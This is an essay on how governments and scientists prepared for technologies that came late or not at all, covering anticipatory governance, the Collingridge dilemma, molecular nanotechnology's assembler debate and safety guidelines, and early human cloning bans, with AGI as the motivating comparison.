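# Preparing for technologies that came late or never came, and what the record implies for AGI

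## What does it mean to prepare for a technology before it exists?

Governments, scientists and campaigners have often prepared for technologies that did not yet exist, and those technologies have often arrived decades late, in another form, or not at all. In 2005 the US National Science Foundation gave Arizona State University a five-year, $6.2 million grant for a centre to study how nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, would change society. As the grant ran out, David Guston (2010) conceded in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, an account of the centre's work, that most nanotechnology then on sale showed little trace of the revolution that had justified the investment.

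Choosing what to prepare for had also been hard. The foundation had first considered funding a single centre at about $13 million, then split the award between two universities. With the smaller budget, Arizona State cut its four planned themes to two, keeping human enhancement along with privacy and security. It dropped equity along with environmental health and safety, although health and environmental worries were behind many calls for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. By 2010 the centre had replaced privacy with equity and was about to drop human enhancement.

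Preparation covers anything people do in advance because they expect a technology, including research, rules, institutions, treaties, standards and promises. A technology is late if it arrives well after the date its preparers worked to, or still has not arrived. Some preparation may keep its value even then, so lateness alone does not prove that money was wasted. Molecular nanotechnology, human cloning, fusion power, deep-sea mining and code-breaking quantum computers all offer evidence on whether it does. This evidence matters now because people are preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across virtually the full range of cognitive work, though definitions vary. The expected date of AGI has lately moved closer, so a record of late arrivals is an imperfect guide to it.

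### Anticipatory governance

The Arizona centre called its approach anticipatory governance. Guston defines the term in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) as a broad capacity in society to act on many kinds of input and so manage new knowledge-based technologies "while such management is still possible". Governance here includes more than government. Guston places it between the two extremes that tend to dominate debate, going ahead with a technology and banning it. The options in between include licences, liability rules, treaties, standards, testing regimes, codes of conduct, and public action from education to protest.

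Foresight, one of the three capacities involved, means working out several plausible futures in enough detail to argue about them. The centre ran one workshop with a laboratory that was designing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The participants developed scenarios for the device, and Guston reports that the researchers then changed the focus of their work.

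Engagement involves the public in what should be a two-way exchange. In spring 2008 the centre organised the National Citizens' Technology Forum, in which lay people at six US sites deliberated on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Guston argues that the forum showed ordinary citizens can reach discerning judgments about an emerging technology, but acknowledges reasonable concerns about its online sessions and the demands on participants.

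In integration, social scientists work alongside natural scientists and engineers. One team joined a laboratory's normal meetings five times in a semester to discuss whatever ethical concerns came up. The main one was the treatment of the laboratory's animals, most of them primates. The scientists already faced that problem, so the talks could be useful even if no forecast about their research came true. However, all three examples come from the centre's account of its own work, and a laboratory that changes its focus after a workshop might have changed it anyway.

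Guston adds that the capacities work only in combination. A citizens' forum needs scenarios to discuss, and laboratory researchers need to hear the values that the forum brings out. Running all the capacities together takes large, long-term funding, which is awkward if the technology arrives late.

Anticipation, in this usage, differs from prediction. Guston traces the word to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand and ties it to "capacity" and "capability". Urueña's *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (2022) gives an everyday example of acting on a prediction, in which someone sees a forecast of rain and picks up an umbrella. Anticipatory governance instead has people practise on many futures, so that they cope better with whichever one comes. The OECD's *Anticipatory innovation* recommends the same approach to governments. Its drawback is that a set of plausible futures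 can never turn out false, so good foresight can't be told from bad by the usual test of a forecast, which is whether the thing happened.

The idea grew partly out of "anticipatory democracy", which the futurist Alvin Toffler proposed at the start of the 1970s as a remedy for "future shock", the alienation he blamed on technological change. *Anticipatory Governance* (Ramos, 2014) reports that dozens of American projects took it up in that decade. Some had hundreds of citizens, and a few had thousands, working out goals and budget priorities for a state or region. One analysis listed adequate funding among the factors that made such projects succeed, which meant about $100,000 a year in the mid-1970s, or some $360,000 in 2005 money.

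It also grew out of technology assessment, the practice of advising lawmakers on the likely effects of new technologies. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1974 until 1995, when Congress abolished it. In *Real-time technology assessment*, Guston and Sarewitz (2002) treated the abolition as a chance to start again. They argued that an office advising a legislature is too far from the laboratory and mostly helps society respond to what researchers have already produced, so they wanted social research to be part of the research programme from the outset. Their scheme has four parts: studying past technologies that resemble the new one, mapping who is researching what, tracking press coverage and public attitudes for early warning, and assessing possible effects with the public taking part. One of their examples is a crystal with nanoscale pores that could float in dirty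 air and trap pollutants. People would eventually ask what happens when they breathe it in, and the developers would do better to hear that question before they have a product.

In their 2002 paper, they wrote that technological change is largely unpredictable "and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston later gave that name to a whole programme. The two positions are compatible only because the phrase, which implied foreknowledge in 2002, had come to mean readiness without foreknowledge by 2010.

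In 2002, Guston and Sarewitz argued for such readiness by analogy with hurricanes. Nobody can predict an individual hurricane far ahead, yet construction codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because hurricanes recur and engineers know what wind does to a roof, while a technology that nobody has built has no such record. Guston and Sarewitz suggest studying past technologies as a partial substitute, but warn that each case has its own circumstances and cannot simply be extrapolated.

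In the 2014 paper, Guston answers three further complaints: that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that working so closely with scientists makes social researchers complicit in scientific hubris. Other critics attack what they call speculative ethics, moral debate about technologies that people assume are feasible but have not shown to be. Writers on government planning use "anticipatory governance" in a more administrative sense, to mean systems that feed foresight into policy. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* includes one definition of it as a "system of systems".

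### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until a technology's effects are clear has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. Early on, people can still steer a technology but know too little about its harms to justify steering it. The harms appear only after firms have sold it and customers have arranged their lives around it. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Stilgoe and Guston, *Responsible research and innovation*). Car manufacturers, for example, had put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators made them clean up the exhaust. Collingridge called this late condition entrenchment, though the more common word now is lock-in.

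Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, and that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as early or late. This vagueness matters for a technology that is decades overdue. People learn about a technology's social effects mostly by using it, so a technology can stay "early" for half a century, and lawmakers who wait may learn a lot about the engineering but almost nothing about the social effects.

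Collingridge proposed remedies, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them. Most are ways to keep decisions correctable. He recommends keeping several technical options available, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and keeping down the "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he recommends the option with low fixed costs, so that less money is wasted if it was the wrong one. This approach gives up some economies of scale in exchange for option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Liebert and Schmidt suspect that anyone who took Collingridge's criteria seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

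*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that surveys some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks, suggests that the dilemma is less severe in practice than it sounds. A new product often does harm by familiar means, such as a known pollutant, and regulators can act on the pollutant without fully understanding the product. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the paths to disaster are hard to calculate, but engineers could build in several layers of protection, and having a fairly small number of competent operators made supervision easier. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is diffuse and ill-defined. A technology that nobody has built will often have at least one of those features.

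A preparation can become entrenched as well. Lawmakers may easily agree on rules for an industry that does not exist, since nobody has much to lose yet. If the assumptions behind the rules later prove wrong, an agency, its staff and whoever gained from the bargain may by then depend on the rules. Collingridge was writing about technologies, but a law passed early to escape his dilemma can also become hard to change by the time its flaws are known.

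### How expectations fail

An expected technology can arrive late, early, in a different form, or not at all, and each of these outcomes does different damage.

The later a technology arrives, the more upkeep its preparations require. Upkeep is the money, staff and attention needed each year to keep a preparation usable until somebody needs it. Preparers can't reliably tell, on any given date, whether a technology will never come or is twenty years away, so each year they must choose again whether to maintain the preparation or let it lapse.

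When a technology arrives in a different form, the change is harder to notice because the name may stay the same. Molecular nanotechnology meant programmable molecular machines that would build products atom by atom, but the products sold as nanotechnology were mostly materials containing very small particles or structures. Rules written for the machines might not cover these materials, or might cover them only by accident.

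When a technology arrives early, preparation for it is unfinished. Guston and Sarewitz describe something close to this with genetically modified organisms, where the parties had no satisfactory way of dealing with the issue until it was too late. A plan that depends on a long lead time does worst in this case, even if it would have worked well for a technology that arrived late.

Sometimes preparation helps make the expectation come true. In Collingridge's example, which Genus and Stirling retell, electricity planners forecast generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the larger supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. Anyone who judges the planners by their accuracy will give them too much credit.

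### Kinds of preparation

Preparations fall roughly into five kinds: knowledge, institutions, binding rules, technical standards, and norms or promises. Knowledge includes research, surveys, scenarios and trained people, and most of what the Arizona centre produced belongs here. It is easy to store, but it goes out of date and the people who understand it move on. An institution, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, needs a budget every year and political support. Ramos describes futures commissions, semi-independent bodies that advise governments on the long term, as vulnerable to losing that support because a change of government can leave them at odds with those in power. Australia's commission no longer exists.

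Binding rules are laws, treaties, licences and bans. They can cost little to keep in force, so people may not bother to repeal them. Technical standards are specifications that engineers build to, and they have little effect until somebody adopts them. A standard can become a binding rule, as when a city makes a construction code law.

Norms and promises depend on consent. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to draw up guidelines for their own work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Such promises are quick to make and easy to revise, but they are also easy to abandon when the technology becomes profitable.

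### Judging a preparation

Whether a preparation was worth making depends on four questions:

1. Did anyone later use it?
2. Would the same thing have existed without it?
3. What did its upkeep cost?
4. Did it do harm before anyone needed it?

A use counts even if nobody planned it. The second question is the hardest, because we can't see what would have happened without the preparation. A comparison helps where there is one, such as a country that did not prepare or an industry that wrote much the same standard for its own reasons. Without one, the answer is often a guess. Upkeep is easier to trace when it appears in a budget, but the time and attention of busy officials usually don't appear there. A preparation can also fail on upkeep by lapsing. If the sponsors stop paying a year before the technology arrives, their earlier spending may achieve very little.

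People tend to forget the fourth question because a measure that nobody has used seems harmless. A ban can still stop useful research in the meantime, and a reassuring promise can reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act. Asilomar did less obvious harm, if its critics are right. Some scientists still cite the meeting as proof that researchers can manage an emerging problem themselves, so it does well on the first question. But Stilgoe and Guston report the criticism that the participants limited the debate to health and safety and left out who would own and profit from the new techniques. On that view, the meeting left scientists and policymakers unprepared for the later fights over industrial biotechnology.

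## What was prepared for molecular nanotechnology, and what became of it?

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who wrote guidelines for experiments they could already do, the people who prepared for molecular nanotechnology had only designs on paper. Most of the early designs came from one American engineer, K. Eric Drexler. He began *Engines of Creation* (1986) by observing that industry has always handled atoms in bulk, from chipping flint to etching silicon. Living cells handle them more exactly. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order encoded by a strand of RNA. Drexler took this as proof that programmable molecular machines are physically possible, and asked what engineers could do with machines of their own design.

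### How an assembler was meant to work

Drexler expected the technology to come in stages. Biochemists would first learn to design proteins that fold into a chosen shape, and engineers would use those proteins as machine parts. Proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, so engineers would then use the protein machines to build better ones, including the assembler, from tougher materials.

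An assembler would hold a partly built object, bring a small reactive molecule up against a chosen spot on it, let the two bond, and move on to the next spot. Chemists can't do this by stirring things together, because a large molecule might have a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, and small molecules drifting in a liquid can't be aimed at just one of them. Drexler thought that this control would let an assembler build almost anything that natural law allows, including more assemblers. In 1986 he described the device as resembling a factory smaller than a living cell, with conveyor belts inside and arms outside, and said an advanced one might have a million atoms and up to ten thousand moving parts (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

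A single assembler adding a few atoms at a time would take far too long to make anything visible. The plan therefore needed billions of assemblers, and the cheap way to get them was to have assemblers copy themselves. Their number would double with each round of copying. If a round took fifteen minutes, one assembler would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) in nine hours.

The same arithmetic made the idea frightening, because a replicator that escaped and could feed on ordinary matter might keep copying itself. Drexler himself warned, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, that artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The scenario became famous as "grey goo".

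Drexler expected all this "within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036, so the forecast has not strictly failed yet. The range was too wide to be much help to a planner, because preparing for 1996 would require quite different steps from preparing for 2036. But he thought the stakes were too high to wait and see, and said that waiting could lead to many millions of deaths.

### Smalley's objections

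Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, a family of cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley nonetheless credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his own work in the field. Interviewed by Pescovitz for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (1997), he described two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". A robot hand that places single atoms needs fingers smaller than atoms, but the fingers must be made of atoms. The atoms in the fingers will also tend to bond with the atom they are carrying, so the hand can't let go.

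Both problems come from the difficulty of controlling every atom involved in a reaction. Smalley reckoned that ten or twenty neighbouring atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so the hand would have to manage as many as sixty separate motions at once. In 1997 he still thought a catalyst or an enzyme on the end of the finger could get round this, saying "then I think you can do it". But four years later, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), his article in Scientific American, called both problems fundamental, and its heading gave "never" as the answer to how soon such robots would arrive.

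Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter, and the two debated in print in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without being held. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry this way without fingers.

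Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this would limit what Drexler's machines could make. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and a machine that works in water can't make silicon, steel, copper or most of the other materials of modern industry. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together without a solvent, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that he had seen no convincing argument that the reactions which do work would make more than "a very, very short list".

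The dispute came down to how many useful reactions a machine can run reliably by positioning molecules with no liquid around them. Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that answered this. Drexler had the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, and Smalley had a chemist's knowledge of how reactions go wrong. Smalley went too far when he took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him. Drexler relied on enzymes in his first letter but dropped them in his second, which left his dry chemistry without a close example in nature.

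The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies, presented the exchange as a concession by Smalley. The New Atlantis (2004) went further, saying that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version since he set it out rigorously a dozen years earlier. That may be true, but a design can go unrefuted for a long time if nobody tries to build it.

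### The 2006 review and the years since

Congress asked for an official opinion, and the National Research Council gave a cautious one in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The report first covered self-assembly, in which molecules drift in a fluid until they settle into a stable pattern. The committee judged this feasible for simple materials and devices, but unlikely to work for complex objects in large quantities, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors.

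If each part has a chance p of going in wrong, an object with n parts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of coming out perfect. With one error in 10,000, an object of 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 90% of the time, but an object of 100,000 parts does so about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's factories were meant to avoid this buildup of errors by controlling where each part goes and discarding bad parts, so the finding did not rule them out.

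The committee took no position on whether those factories were feasible. It knew of no verifiable experiments that would allow anyone to predict their speed, error rate or efficiency, and it recommended doing some. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject in about 2015, noted that the committee had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but had declined to rely on them. Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the Royal Society gave the question only a couple of pages and cited very few sources. The American committee's view, that feasibility had not been shown either way, seems better supported.

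Researchers made real progress on placing single atoms. The National Academy of Sciences edition of the review describes covering a silicon wafer with one layer of hydrogen atoms, then removing chosen atoms with a current from a very sharp tip. In 2004 scientists connected with an Australian quantum computing project used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning at this scale. It calculated that if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving every five years, industry would reach this scale in about forty years, or the mid-2040s. Even then, the technique would only pattern surfaces, which is far short of a machine that builds solid objects to order.

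The first step on Drexler's route has gone better. Biochemists can now design proteins that fold as intended, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. The later steps haven't followed. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy that a powerful form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other specialists it interviewed expected it to take longer. That decade has passed without the investment or the agreement. As of the end of 2026, researchers can design proteins, fold DNA and place single atoms on flat surfaces, but nobody has built an assembler. Drexler blames the slow progress on the lack of consensus about feasibility, while the physicist Richard Jones mostly blames the difficulty of the science.

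### The Foresight Guidelines

The most direct preparation for assemblers was a set of safety rules. At least a dozen people, including Drexler, drafted them at a workshop in Monterey, California, over a weekend in February 1999. Their precedent was the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, the official successor to Asilomar. The Foresight Institute put version 3.7 of the rules online for comment in 2000. Its central rule reads, "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment."

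The drafters then suggested ways for engineers to meet it:

- Make the replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it starves if it escapes.
- Broadcast the signals it needs for copying, so that its operators can stop it by switching off the transmitter.
- Route the control signals through the whole device, so that a piece of it can't work alone.
- Give it a termination date.
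- Encrypt its blueprint in such a way that any copying error scrambles the whole thing.

The last of these was meant to prevent evolution. Living things evolve because a gene often still works after a small copying error, but a blueprint of this kind never would. The drafters also wanted audit trails, and they wanted to limit the means of development to those who had agreed to the rules. Customers could have the finished products without restriction.

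They did not endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. That is a fair worry about bans, but it applies at least as strongly to voluntary guidelines, which are less demanding and have no inspectors. The safeguards would have helped against accidents by careful people but offered very little protection against someone who wanted a dangerous replicator.

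By 2004 the Foresight Institute had changed its position. In version 4 it said that molecular manufacturing needs no self-replicating machines, and that developers should leave them out except in approved and controlled circumstances. Neil Jacobstein rewrote the text as three scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5 on each item. The 2000 version did not mention people inhaling small particles. Version 4 made the toxicology of nanomaterials an early priority, though it described their safety as a separate matter from molecular nanotechnology.

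In the draft of version 6 of *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) properly separated nanoscale materials from "productive nanosystems", the new name for molecular factories. The materials were already on sale and needed better industrial hygiene, while the nanosystems might take more than a decade. Jacobstein also admitted that the original aim, to get organisations that sponsored the research to adopt the rules, had run into trouble: "Explicit discussion of long term risks and potential regulation of industry made acceptance difficult."

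Nobody has yet had an assembler to apply the Guidelines to. Ralph Merkle attached them to his testimony to Congress in June 1999, and Jacobstein discussed them at the National Academy workshop that fed into the 2006 review. He believed they had started a useful conversation, which is plausible but hard to check. They took only some meetings and a good deal of Jacobstein's time. They were also easy to revise, and were revised when the engineering argument changed, whereas a statute with the same central rule might still address the 1986 design.

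The main weakness was in sustaining the preparations. Open Philanthropy found that the Foresight Institute had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which had co-sponsored the Monterey workshop, took in $2,194.

### Joy's relinquishment and the retreat from grey goo

The Monterey group was still debating whether its rules were ready for wide publication when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots differ from earlier dangers because they can copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

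Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, a history of US research on nanotechnology's social effects, count 183 mentions of "nanotechnology" in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They give Joy's essay much of the credit for the rise, though the government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative the year the essay appeared, and universities were advertising their own work. Relinquishment never became policy, and federal spending through the initiative rose from $270 million at its launch to $961 million in 2004. Joy joined a Foresight session in May 2000 and suggested a much milder measure, requiring developers to carry insurance, which Jacobstein worked into the Guidelines.

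Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that the essay hardened scientific opinion against assemblers. If runaway nanobots were possible, there was a strong case for stopping some research. They speculate that scientists found this unthinkable and so concluded that the nanobots were impossible. The timing weakens part of this account, since Smalley was already talking about fat and sticky fingers in 1997, before the essay appeared. But Smalley did worry that frightening stories would reduce public support for the field. He ended the 2003 exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had just read the thirty best essays from a competition in Houston-area schools, and nearly half the pupils assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

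In June 2004 Drexler and Phoenix withdrew much of the case for fearing runaway replicators. Their paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute announced in *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), argued for factories in place of free-roaming assemblers. Small fixed tools would make small parts, larger tools would join them into bigger parts, and so on up to a finished product. A tool taken out of the factory would do nothing. Because the factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of assemblers, nobody would have a commercial reason to do the hard work of designing a replicator that could survive outdoors.

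The paper did not show that such replicators were impossible. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, accepted that physical law allows them, but called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from what people might choose to do with the technology, above all in making weapons. The growth central to the original idea also remained possible, because a desktop factory of this kind could still make more factories, though under somebody's control. Asked what he would do differently, Drexler said he would have described desktop factories sooner and picked a less catchy name than "grey goo".

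Drexler's warning is the best candidate here for a preparation that did harm before anyone needed it. He wrote it so that readers would weigh the risks of nanotechnology along with the benefits. By his own later account, it fed a cycle of fear and denial that held back both research and sensible discussion, and a few people even took the prospect of a nanotechnology disaster as a reason to develop AI faster. It is unclear how much research the warning held back, but it may not have been much if Jones is right that the science was simply hard.

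### The 2003 act and its social research

Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in 2003. Most of it aimed to speed up research, but it also required federally funded nanotechnology centres to address societal, ethical and environmental concerns and, as far as possible, to combine that work with the laboratory research. It called for regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels. One clause specifically mentioned the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence or to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". The philosopher Alfred Nordmann later accused nanoethics of treating such distant prospects as if they were imminent.

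Fear of assemblers contributed to this. Witnesses at a House hearing in April 2003 included Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepted some of Drexler's technical assumptions. Bennett and Sarewitz interpreted the social clauses as partly a response to the anxiety Joy had stirred up. The New Atlantis argued that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had in mind Drexler's version rather than products such as stain-free trousers.

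But the legislative history that Bennett and Sarewitz collected from congressional staff is more ordinary. The staff thought the Human Genome Project's ethics programme had failed because it was cut off from the science, and one of them called fixing this "common sense". A Democratic representative got the public discussions added in return for supporting the bill. The AI clause reflected one member's concerns. Senate staff wanted a national centre because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of their committee's senior Democrat, had a good chance of winning it. The National Science Foundation had already promised social research at the start of the initiative, following the genome project's example. Some programme of this kind would probably have existed even without concern about grey goo.

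It was also small. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that the foundation spent about $10 million on social research over the initiative's first four years, less than 0.4% of the roughly $2.7 billion that the federal government spent on nanotechnology in that time. The genome project had to spend 5% on its equivalent, and the same share for nanotechnology would have been $135 million. The foundation considered funding a single national centre before it split the award, but even that centre's annual cost would have been only about 0.25% of the $1.1 billion that agencies reported spending in 2005.

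By the 2015 budget, the initiative was receiving more than $1.5 billion a year. Open Philanthropy found that none of it went to a focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing, as Drexler's technology was now called. It also heard that few academics studying the ethics and law of nanotechnology were working on Drexler's version. The social research had moved to nanomaterials after the funding did.

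### What was useful for nanomaterials

The risks of nanomaterials are much more familiar. According to Jacobstein's 2006 draft, people may inhale the particles or absorb them through the skin, and some particles may pass from the blood into the brain. Existing safety law covered particles in general, but mostly did not account for how a substance's properties can change when its particles are small enough.

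Work on the safety of nanomaterials has turned out to be the most useful part of the effort. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency redirected its nanotechnology resources to the toxicity of nanomaterials, a change the National Research Council attributes to coordination under the initiative. The council's committee found some evidence of harm in laboratory animals, but said the evidence overall was inconclusive because experiments had been poorly controlled. It recommended more research and, in the meantime, simple precautions for workers and the public. The International Organization for Standardization set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005, and has since published guidance on handling nanomaterials safely at work and a common vocabulary, which laboratories need in order to compare results on a "nanoparticle". The initiative also paid to train graduate students, whose skills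 would be useful whether or not assemblers arrived.

Very little of this seems to have come from the fear of assemblers. Toxicologists and factory inspectors already had reasons to worry about fine dust. In 1999, before Joy's essay, the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had opposed genetically modified crops, was asking about health, the environment and who would benefit. Foresight took up particle toxicology only later, as a separate subject. Public alarm may have made it easier to fund safety research of every kind, which is the strongest argument for a connection, but the small sums spent on social research don't suggest an alarmed government. The shared name "nanotechnology" probably mattered more than any shared reasoning, since it put molecular machines and sunscreen particles in the same budget and the same hearings.

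Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley draw a more hopeful lesson, that broad engagement with the public and other interested groups helped nanotechnology avoid serious problems. Their view has some merit, because nanotechnology never faced the kind of public backlash that genetically modified food did, even though some of the same campaigners took an interest in it. Early talks between companies, regulators and critics may have removed some causes of conflict.

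But other factors could explain why nanotechnology avoided controversy. The machines that frightened people never arrived, and the products that did were mostly ingredients and coatings that buyers hardly noticed. Public engagement also came late. Bennett and Sarewitz complain that nanotechnology had a fifteen-year head start on serious thinking about how to govern it, and that scholars of science and society took an interest only when federal grants appeared, in about 2001. A fair test would compare countries that sold similar products but consulted their publics to very different degrees. Without such a test, the claim that engagement kept the public calm is reasonable but unproven, and the fact that the products were so modest explains the calm at least as well.

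## What was prepared for human cloning, and did the bans matter?

Governments that moved to ban human cloning in 1997 had firmer evidence than anyone who prepared for assemblers, because scientists had already cloned a sheep. On 23 February that year, a British newspaper reported that the Roslin Institute in Scotland had produced a lamb, Dolly, from an adult ewe's cell. Nobody had yet cloned a human embryo, let alone a child, but several people soon announced that they would.

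### How cloning works

To clone an animal by nuclear transfer, the method used to create Dolly the sheep, scientists remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an unfertilised egg. They place a body cell from the animal they want to copy against the emptied egg and fuse the two with a pulse of electricity. Chemical signals then make the fused cell divide as a fertilised egg would. If it grows into an embryo, they transfer it to a surrogate mother. In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely puts the number of failed attempts before Dolly at 250.

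Pattinson and Kind (2017), in *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*, point out that scientists put the whole body cell into the egg. The clone therefore gets mitochondria, small structures with a little DNA of their own, from both cells, and is not quite a perfect genetic copy. British judges and school textbooks have often described scientists as moving only the body cell's nucleus.

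Reproductive cloning means placing a cloned embryo in a womb to produce a child. In non-reproductive cloning, scientists grow the embryo for five or six days and then destroy it to obtain stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Transplanted stem cells from an embryo cloned from the patient should not provoke an immune reaction. Both procedures start with the same kind of embryo, so it is hard to legislate on one without taking a position on the other.

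### The response to Dolly

President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning on 4 March 1997, nine days after news broke of Dolly, the cloned sheep. He acknowledged that the government wasn't funding any, according to the Associated Press article *Clinton bars federal research on human cloning*. He also gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to consider the ethics and the law.

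In *Recommendations of the Commission*, the National Bioethics Advisory Commission said it could not settle whether cloning a child would always be wrong, but its members agreed that it was far too dangerous for the child at the time. They recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, with a review of the science and the ethics before then. Research on animals, DNA and cell lines would continue. They wrote that "time is an ally" because animal experiments would show whether the method could be made safe.

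The ETC Group, then called RAFI, complained that the commission had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety. The complaint is fair about the commission's consensus, which rested on safety, but its discussion also covered individuality, family life and eugenics. A ban based on safety loses its main justification if the technique becomes safe, so it was sensible to give the proposed ban an expiry date.

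Clinton sent Congress a bill in June 1997, but no federal ban followed. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, a history from a journal opposed to all human cloning, describes how the bills failed. Most Republicans wanted to ban cloned embryos for any purpose, while most Democrats wanted to ban only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, so that stem-cell research could go on. Opponents called the narrower ban "clone-and-kill" because it would let researchers only freeze or destroy a cloned embryo. The House passed the broad ban by 265 votes to 162 in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. The House rejected a narrow ban by 213 to 204 in 2007.

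Hardly anyone in these debates defended cloning a child. Baptist Press reported that all the members of President Bush's bioethics council wanted to ban reproductive cloning in their 2002 report, but split ten to seven, with one abstention, over a moratorium on cloning for research. By The New Atlantis's count, seven states banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on human cloning.

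European governments moved faster. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened a protocol against human cloning for signature on 12 January 1998. Nineteen countries signed it that day, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of the British Parliament. It came into force in March 2001. The protocol bans any attempt to create a human being "genetically identical" to another, and defines this as having the same nuclear genes, so the ban applies even if their mitochondrial genes differ. It is less clear whether the protocol covers research. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004), a survey of cloning law in thirty countries, notes that the Dutch government signed with a statement that "human beings" means people who have been born.

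The American dispute recurred at the United Nations. Member states all opposed reproductive cloning and had begun work on a binding treaty against it, but some would accept only a treaty that also banned research cloning. On 8 March 2005, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life", by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States, Germany and Italy voted for it, while Britain, China, India and South Korea voted against. According to the United Nations (2005), the British delegate blamed the loss of a treaty on countries that would not let others permit research cloning, and said the declaration would not affect British policy.

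### A British law written for the wrong technique

Britain seemed to have dealt with cloning seven years before the news of Dolly. In 1982, four years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what should be allowed. The members disagreed about the moral status of the human embryo, so they concentrated on how people should treat one (Jackson, 2024, *Regulating embryo models in the UK*). Parliament followed with the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Anyone who wanted to create or keep a human embryo outside the body now needed a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. No licence could allow research on an embryo after 14 days, or after the primitive streak appeared if that was sooner. The streak marks the point after which an embryo can no longer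 split into identical twins.

The act also contained a clause aimed at cloning, which said that no licence could authorise "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from another person or embryo. The drafters evidently expected a cloner to start with an embryo. The Roslin scientists started with an egg, so the clause, read literally, did not cover their method.

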